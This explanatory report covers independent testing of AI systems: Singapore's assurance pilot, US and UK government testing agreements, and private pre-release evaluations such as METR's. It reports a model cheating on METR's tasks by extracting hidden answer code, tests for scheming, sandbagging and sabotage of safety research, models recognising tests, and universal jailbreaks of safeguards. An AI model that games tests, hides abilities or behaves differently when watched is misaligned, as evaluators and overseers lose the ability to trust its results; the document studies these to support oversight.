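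The pilot also treated too much caution as a fault in the airport's chatbot, because a chatbot can score well on content safety by refusing every doubtful request. It therefore measured how many of the refused requests the chatbot should have answered. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) reports that the participants had no standard robustness benchmarks for public-facing chatbots to help them interpret the results.

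The job-screening tool came from MIND Interview, a Taiwanese start-up. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes how the testing firm Fairly AI tested it with invented candidates of different sexes and races. Fairly AI used the impact ratio, which compares outcomes across groups without accounting for who was qualified. A tester who invents candidates can give every group the same qualifications, which removes the difference between groups that caused the conflict in the lending example. But the result may not hold for real applicants, because their recorded qualifications differ across groups.

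Thirteen of the 17 projects had difficulty finding or creating suitable test data. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most testers used only a few hundred test cases. To score the answers, 14 testers used another language model as a judge and 13 used human reviewers, often to check the automated scores. At Changi General Hospital, the tester also checked steps inside the application. It compared the facts the model had extracted with a version that a human expert had approved, then used the decision tree in the medical guidelines to check which recommendation followed from those facts.

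A test of a few hundred cases can reveal common faults but will probably miss rare ones. With 300 cases, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a fault that affects one answer in 100, but only a 26% chance for a fault that affects one in 1,000. Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, wrote in the pilot's report that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. That figure is too low if each prompt is an independent trial. In that case, 10,000 prompts would give a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000.

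IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results. This probably made it easier for companies to take part, but it also means the public knows how the testers designed their tests but not how many applications passed. The pilot is good evidence that outside testing makes companies define vague goals, though it cannot show how much safer or fairer their systems became.

### The pilot's successor

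In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the participants asked for common standards, so that two testers would reach the same result on the same system, and for accreditation of testing firms. The foundation has since set up a programme that accredits testers for 12 months at a time. IMDA has also written a voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. The draft covered four risks and left out bias, but the current version includes bias in decision-making. The kit also includes guidance for companies on how to decide which scores are good enough.

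The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) reports that it was still running in May 2026, and that tests last up to three months and end in a published case study or report. An application must add something new to what IMDA and the foundation already know. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) gives AI agents and inappropriate disclosure of data as examples. Results remain confidential unless a participant asks to share them and the authorities agree. Regulators may observe a test unless the company objects.

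### What a passed test leaves out

Some principles have no agreed measure. AI Verify's toolkit can compare a lending model's error rates, but it has no equivalent calculation for societal well-being. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends separating criteria that evaluators can already check from those that still lack reliable methods. It also recommends that evaluators disclose when no validated method exists for the question they are assessing. Without that disclosure, a reader may assume from a completed checklist that the evaluators measured every principle on it.

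A result also holds only for the version and use that the evaluator tested. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that one company uses to draft emails and another uses to screen job applicants. Testing how well it drafts emails reveals little about how it treats applicants. Updates can also make a result out of date. Changi Airport's chatbot platform was upgraded midway through the pilot, so even a short test may cover more than one version.

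Readers may also mistake a pass for ethical approval. A lending model could satisfy the bank's chosen measure of fairness while the bank uses it to sell ruinously expensive loans to both groups. Companies that use AI Verify are asked to identify unacceptable uses of their systems, but they write that list themselves. The Sandbox does not grant regulatory approval. According to Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*, Resaro and the non-profit Partnership on AI have proposed replacing pass or fail with a five-level scale for each quality of a system, and repeating the assessment over time. A scale would make it harder to present one good score as a verdict on the whole system, though someone would still have to decide which qualities to include.

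### The case for testing everyday uses

Singapore's programmes test ordinary applications, while most of the debate about independent evaluation concerns frontier models and catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluation should cover both. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Those organisations need to know how a system affects their staff and customers in their own setting, and they cannot learn this from a test of whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

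They argue that focusing on frontier developers confuses the company under evaluation with the people who need the evidence, and lets developers set the agenda. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected thousands of people would not qualify.

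Organisations that use AI also struggle to test it alone, because the developer holds much of the information. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside developer for data about its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor asked for the data, the agency could not provide credible and complete records in time, which hampered the audits. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to share such information with evaluators under security controls.

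One objection is that qualified evaluators are scarce, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge, and should assess the worst risks first. Kalkar and colleagues also work for organisations, including the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, that might gain from a larger market for evaluation. But they would reserve independent verification for uses where, for example, the harm could be severe or hard to reverse, and accept a company's own tests or existing industry rules elsewhere. Testing ethics principles may also take fewer evaluators away from the worst risks than the objection implies. Many of the Singapore pilot's tests took no more than 100 hours, and they relied on people who knew the work the AI was doing, such as a doctor who could judge a summary of a medical report.

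## Testing agreements with governments

Singapore's testers mostly checked whether an application did its job, while the American and British governments test whether frontier models could help someone break into a computer network or build a chemical or biological weapon. Neither government has a general legal right to examine a model before its release, so these tests depend on agreements with the developers.

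### How a government test works

In the United States, developers make these agreements with CAISI, a small office in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In autumn 2026 the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST describes it as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. The agreements allow the office to test models before and after release and to do research with the companies.

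The developer then hands over a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that refusals do not hide what it can do. Apart from the safeguards, the model should be close to the version the company will release. ARC never received the release version of GPT-4 when it tested the model.

Specialists from other agencies join the centre's staff for some tests and regularly give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the centre convenes. Private evaluators would struggle to copy the tests the centre can run in classified environments. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants compulsory government tests, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

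Tom's Hardware reports that the centre mainly tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. The joint American and British test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 also examined how well the model could write software and help develop AI, and how well its safeguards worked. Little of this work deals with fairness or the other everyday concerns covered by AI Verify.

After the tests, the developer decides what to change. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". They are also meant to show officials what AI can do and how the United States compares with its competitors, a purpose they can serve even if the developer changes nothing.

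The two institutes published an overview of the Sonnet test about a month after the model's release, though no rule required them to. The public usually cannot learn what a government test found unless the government or the company chooses to reveal it.

These agreements do not let the government block a release. A developer could receive a damning report and still launch the model the next day. Officials would have to persuade the company to wait or use a power they hold outside the agreements.

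### From two agreements to five

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. The companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The two institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet within two months.

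The agreements outlasted the administration that made them. Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the institute's renaming as CAISI in June 2025 as a break with people who used national security as a pretext for regulation. But the centre's core work stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware. In its AI Action Plan a month later, the Trump administration told the centre to lead the assessment of models for national security risks, and told regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing laws to AI. If regulators do, a bad test result could have legal consequences that the agreements do not provide for.

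On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Action Plan and Lutnick's directives. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, although Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

NIST's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations is hard to interpret because the announcement did not specify how long they took or whether retesting the same model counted as a new evaluation. All of them could have been thorough, or a few could have been thorough and many short.

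### The freeze of June 2026

A month later, the government showed that it could stop a model without using a testing agreement. On 12 June 2026, it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the models. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for its customers.

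The government acted after a partner company, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the methods simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. On 26 June, Reuters reported that the government would let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls on both models had been lifted. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models.

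The government acted under export law after a warning from another company. But the episode probably changed how developers see voluntary testing. If officials can freeze a product for 18 days, its developer has a strong reason to let them examine the next one early and fix any problems they find. Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the testing agreements give the government no power of approval.

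OpenAI faced similar pressure. Gold reports that the White House asked the company to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI delayed the wider release but said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

This kind of pressure can make a company take testing seriously, but it is unpredictable. Anthropic and the government did not disclose the risks they had worked on together, so other developers could not tell what they would have to fix to avoid a similar freeze.

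### A secret test for hacking

Ten days before the freeze, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a more regular process for models with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic had prompted the order in April by revealing that its Claude Mythos Preview model was extraordinarily good at finding weaknesses in networks. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that officials had earlier considered making government approval compulsory. Trump had planned to sign an order in late May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, saying he worried the order would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

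The order he signed on 2 June gave the government a maximum of 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the May draft, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The signed order also added the commerce secretary to the officials who have to be consulted.

The process has several steps:

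1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. They also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), an analysis by a law firm.
2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
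3. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.
4. The developer releases the model more widely.

News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before the public release, but BGR and MeriTalk say they come before the developer shares the model with its trusted partners. If the partners then had the model for a month before the public release, the government would start its tests two months before the release.

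David Sacks, the former White House adviser, argued that the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their launches, because the government could test a model while they made their other preparations. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes him as saying that "every day counts" in the AI race. Thirty days is probably enough for many automated tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, solved UK AISI's hardest cyber test in less than six hours. But repairs may take longer. If evaluators find a serious flaw on day 20, the company has to fix it and the evaluators have to check the repair within the remaining ten days.

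Sacks also wrote that the scheme should apply only to models that represent a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, not to every new version. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that it would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper software. These limits let evaluators spend their time on the models most likely to be dangerous. But several small updates can add up to a large change, and attackers can also use foreign models.

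The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not classified, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration had still not published it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say that one took place. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive", but the public cannot check what the evaluators found.

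Reports conflict on who had seen the rules. Constantin writes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Both accounts could be true if the companies read an early draft but not the final text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely excluded open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, from the preview. A small developer that has not seen the rules cannot easily tell whether they cover its model or what it would be agreeing to by taking part.

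Critics from the left and the right objected to the secrecy and formed a coalition to demand publication. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also wrote to the White House. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies were facing a lawsuit by early September.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that an evaluation should give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims. If outsiders don't know the criteria or who the evaluators are, people may suspect that a company passed because of its political connections, or failed for lack of them. The article accepts that the government should keep some details secret because attackers could use them, but finds no reason to hide the definition of a covered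 model or the general criteria.

Semafor's columnist partly defends the scheme. He argues that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, and that the scheme's real use is to warn the government early about new hacking abilities. Officials may want to keep that knowledge private, because it could help American cyber operations as well as defences.

This is a good reason to keep findings secret while the government prepares for a new model. It also makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to answer them. But neither reason requires the government to hide which agencies run the tests or what kinds of model they cover. If officials want a review to reassure the public, they have to publish enough for people to judge it.

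### Britain's institute

UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no legal power to demand a model either, so it could not overrule Anthropic when the company withheld Claude Mythos 5.1. But it has much more money than its American counterpart. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, November 2026) puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies roughly $80 million for the latter.

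UK AISI also publishes much more about its tests. It received Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and published its results that month. The security blog AppSec Adventures gives the main figures in its summary, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a practice system. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

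Real attacks usually involve a long chain of steps, so the institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a company's network and has 32 steps that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

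Mythos Preview's higher average comes mostly from the three attempts it completed, which account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it finished in total. In the other seven attempts, it averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

A month later, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the results. The newer version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

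The rise from three successes to six is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because two versions with the same 45% chance of success on each attempt would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The result on "Cooling Tower" is more convincing because earlier models had never completed that range. Together, the results suggest that a government that tests only one early version may underestimate the model people eventually use.

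The ranges are also a limited guide to real attacks. Tom Quinn, a technology journalist, reports that the test networks were vulnerable, and that UK AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. UK AISI calls evaluations an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact. It wrote in May that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had far exceeded the growth trends it had been tracking, but that it was unclear whether a faster trend had begun.

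UK AISI passes its findings to bodies that can act on them, such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). According to The Decoder, the institute responded to the Mythos Preview results by stressing basic measures such as regular patching and strong access controls, and wrote a joint post with the NCSC on how defenders could prepare for frontier AI and use it. Companies can follow this advice even if Anthropic changes nothing, so a published test has some practical value even though the government cannot block the model.

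Publication also lets outsiders check the institute's reasoning. A reader can see that Mythos Preview had only ten attempts and that the networks lacked strong defences, and decide how much to worry. Nobody outside the American government and the companies can do this with a secret test.

### Doubts about the American centre

CAISI used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, but by August 2026 it had stopped, and members of Congress were asking why. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. When the Associated Press asked the White House about the centre in November, the White House sent a general statement about American leadership in AI and did not answer the specific questions.

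The centre has also lost its leaders. In April 2026, the administration hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director and removed him after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. A government evaluator needs to be independent of the companies it tests, but Burns had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job, so his removal suggested that a director also needed to be politically acceptable to the White House. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

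Tom's Hardware reported in May that the centre had no permanent legal standing and that Congress had passed none of the bills that would provide it. An administration can therefore change the centre's name or priorities without a vote in Congress, as the current one has done.

Its budget limits what it can do, especially now that developers sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has studied tests of agents, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for checking how safely they act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that looks only at the booking may miss a serious mistake made along the way. Evaluators have to examine every step, which takes more time and staff than checking a final answer.

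Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI's ties to the White House had recently grown closer and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An earlier Reuters article, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), supports their account. It cites a report by The Information on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, so the White House may have been involved well before the reporting lines changed.

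Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The risk is greater when the centre publishes nothing, because outsiders cannot check its conclusions against its evidence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also worries that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He says this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

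Others reply that the centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. This argument has some force, because a test has little effect if the people who can act on the result never see it. The freeze in June showed that senior officials can stop a model within days, which an obscure office in a standards agency cannot do on its own.

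But officials could read the centre's findings without managing the people who write them. For example, the centre could send each report to the White House and Congress at the same time, and publish a version without the classified details. That would give the findings a wider audience and make it harder for anyone to change an inconvenient result.

Closeness to the White House also exposes the centre to turnover there. Cairncross had carried out the June order on testing, but in November the administration replaced him with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Trump thought Cairncross lacked the right credentials, according to a person familiar with the change cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report. The centre could therefore lose one of its new managers only weeks after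 the plan for its officials to report to him became public.

The White House also cannot increase the centre's budget by itself, because Congress controls federal spending. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, and some had already accused the administration of deferring too much to technology companies. Democrats may be reluctant to give more money to a centre that answers to the president's staff and does not publish its results.

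## How a private evaluator tests a model before release

Private evaluators have neither classified knowledge nor the backing of export controls, so they depend even more than government institutes on what a developer agrees to provide. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in the summer of 2026, is a useful example because METR published the terms of the engagement along with its findings.

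### From invitation to system card

The developer has a large say in what gets tested, because outsiders need its permission to use an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, the company's claims about a model's abilities and protections. For example, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not capable enough at AI self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up AI research, to count as high risk under the company's safety framework. METR specialises in testing for this ability.

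The two organisations had worked together many times. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports going back to March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. It wrote the other three, which cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without the developers' involvement.

METR then signed a standard non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). Because OpenAI was sharing sensitive information, its communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. METR had accepted the same conditions for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025.

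OpenAI then gave METR access to the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual trained refusals. METR used both through an API, a connection that lets outside software send prompts and receive answers. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire that METR had used in an earlier pilot. This was much more than the same team had received for GPT-4.

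METR did not report how many days it had with GPT-5.6 Sol. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

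### A measurement spoiled by cheating

METR's main test was Time Horizon 1.1, a set of software tasks that take people different lengths of time. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted cheating attempts.

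| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these methods is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement.

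METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach the highest level, Critical, for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well be correct, but it rests partly on OpenAI's own numbers, which an outside test is supposed to check. The problem may also be growing, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the abilities METR cares about most were getting harder to measure.

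### Review and publication

OpenAI reviewed METR's draft report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and that METR's conclusions about risk would not need its approval. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, has said that the material cut from an earlier report on an OpenAI model included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some details of a checklist of assurances. Despite the informal understanding, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

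METR published its report on 26 June. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, links to the report and summarizes it in one paragraph. The summary includes METR's view that the time-horizon result was not robust, but leaves out all three estimates and the warning about OpenAI's power to block conclusions. OpenAI also gives its own explanation for the cheating, that training the model to be more persistent may have led it to keep going by forbidden means.

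Anthropic used a different procedure for Claude Opus 5.5. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR signed off on the final text. The summary addressed whether Claude Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR added that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic wrote that external testing was consistent with its own finding on AI research. Both statements can be true, but someone who reads only the executive summary could easily think METR had confirmed Anthropic's compliance.

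### What SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo Research test

OpenAI divided the testing of GPT-5.6 Sol among specialists. SecureBio tested whether the model could provide enough biological knowledge to help someone cause a catastrophe. It received two pre-release versions and the railfree version, with the filters for biological content switched off. The model's best configuration scored 53.5% on a virology test on which human virologists averaged about 22%. On a harder general biology test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.3%, about nine percentage points higher than GPT-5.5. The gains were smaller on tasks that required actions as well as answers. The railfree version scored 85% on rebuilding published biological AI models from scientific papers, compared with 82% for GPT-5.5.

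SecureBio concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory scientists with little computing experience, but that its judgement and communication had important limits. This conclusion is more useful to a developer than the scores because it identifies who would benefit and what would still limit them.

Irregular, a commercial security company, tests how well AI models can hack. One of its three sets of tests, FrontierCyber, asks a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in current commercial software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. A gap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in ten, which is consistent with Irregular's cautious conclusion that the newer model was equal to the old one or slightly stronger. Some of the flaws GPT-5.6 Sol found were serious and in widely used systems, so even a success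 rate of about 10% matters. Irregular also found that the model still struggled to attack well-defended targets and to hide its activity.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which a model pursues goals of its own while hiding them from the people overseeing it. It also tests for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly to hide an ability. When Apollo gave GPT-5.6 Sol a reason to answer questions wrongly, the model's accuracy did not fall. Overall, Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than its predecessors.

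Four private red-teaming organisations tested the model's safeguards rather than its abilities. They began on 3 June and had more than a month to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the AI monitor that blocks dangerous answers and see in real time how the company's filters had labelled each request, which a real attacker could not do. OpenAI said it had dealt with all their findings before launch.

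UK AISI had similar access and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those too, but UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones. Fixing every reported jailbreak is therefore a good result for the evaluation but weak evidence that the safeguards will hold.

### How access limits conclusions

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things a developer can limit: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three access levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its activations (the values inside the network as it processes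 a prompt), and lets the evaluator fine-tune it.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can support | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | Basic outside assurance and a search for vulnerabilities | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | More targeted tests that draw out abilities and find weaknesses better | A model with a significant jump in ability |
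| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

An evaluator at AL1 that finds nothing dangerous can claim only that its prompts did not bring out a dangerous ability. At AL3, it can train the model on examples of the dangerous task and test it again. If the model still fails at the task, the evaluator has ruled out much more, including some of what a thief could do with a stolen copy. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol falls between levels because METR worked through prompts and outputs, as at AL1, but OpenAI gave it more than minimal information.

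Companies use terms such as "grey box" differently. OpenAI described UK AISI's access to its safeguards as "extensive grey box access". The institute could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the monitor's reasoning, which show how the defences work but little about the inside of the model.

More access also creates more risk for the developer. Someone with enough of the model's word probabilities can work out details of its size and architecture, and an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to defeat them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk with technical controls that let evaluators run deeper analyses without holding a copy of the model, and with legal and physical safeguards borrowed from other industries. Their argument is plausible for leaks but less convincing for staff time, since, as they acknowledge, somebody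 at the company has to build and supervise those controls.

Access to a model does not reveal whether the company uses a more dangerous one internally or ignores its own rules. Brundage and colleagues address this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how much confidence an audit justifies:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly make claims about a particular system.
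- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and less need to take the company's word. It can make broader claims about risk across the company.
- AAL-3 would let the auditor take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted, across all the relevant systems and processes.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything important.

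Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible. This means no outside evaluator can yet rule out being deceived by a determined company.

### What 30 failures prove

Evaluators often have to interpret a negative result. Suppose a model fails all 30 attempts at a simulated attack. If the attempts are independent and the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^30.

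To find the highest success rate that fits this result reasonably well, a statistician can set that chance at 5% and solve for *p*. The answer, about 9.5%, is called the 95% upper bound. The evaluator can say that the success rate is probably below 9.5%, but not that it is zero.

A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 30 attempts about 21% of the time, but an attacker who gave it 50 attempts would have about a 92% chance of at least one success. A model could therefore pass the test and still be useful to an attacker who keeps trying. As in Singapore's pilot, ruling out a success rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 attempts, which is hard to fit into 10 business days if each attempt takes many hours.

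In Irregular's results, GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the nine FrontierCyber challenges in the hardest category. If the nine were a random sample, the model could still be able to solve up to about 28% of all challenges in that category. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence by itself.

Deeper access can help with this problem. If an evaluator can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible short answers, it may be able to tell that the model would give a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries without running that many tests. This is harder for a long task with hundreds of steps.

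### When more attempts do not help

The calculation assumes that the evaluator got the model's best performance, which they may not have if their prompting was weak or their software poor. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time with the evaluator's simple set-up and 15% of the time with the tools a skilled attacker would build. The evaluator will see 30 failures in 30 attempts about 74% of the time and report an upper bound of 9.5%. That bound is correct for the evaluator's set-up, but the attacker's success rate is higher.

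OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives evidence that such gaps are large. When UK AISI raised the computing budget for its simulated network attacks tenfold, performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget tested, so a score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Leaving safeguards on has a similar effect. If a model refuses 24 of 30 attempts, it has tried the attack only six times. If all six fail, the upper bound on its success rate is about 39%, assuming the refusals were unrelated to the difficulty of the attempts. Reporting this result as "no successes in 30 attempts" would be accurate but badly misleading.

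Models that recognise tests are a harder problem because repeating a test may reveal nothing new. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, even a thousand clean runs don't show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.5 had information that high scores might stop its release. It still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, versus 0% of comparison samples.

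Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned suspecting a test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected tests less often, or it may have written down less of its suspicion. In about 70% of samples from one sandbagging test, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose, so a model that suspects a test can't necessarily work out how to pass it.

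Evaluators can at least measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested, as well as how it behaves. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put models in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They separately tested whether the models could tell such scenarios from real use. A low rate of sabotage is more reassuring if the model can't tell the test from real use.

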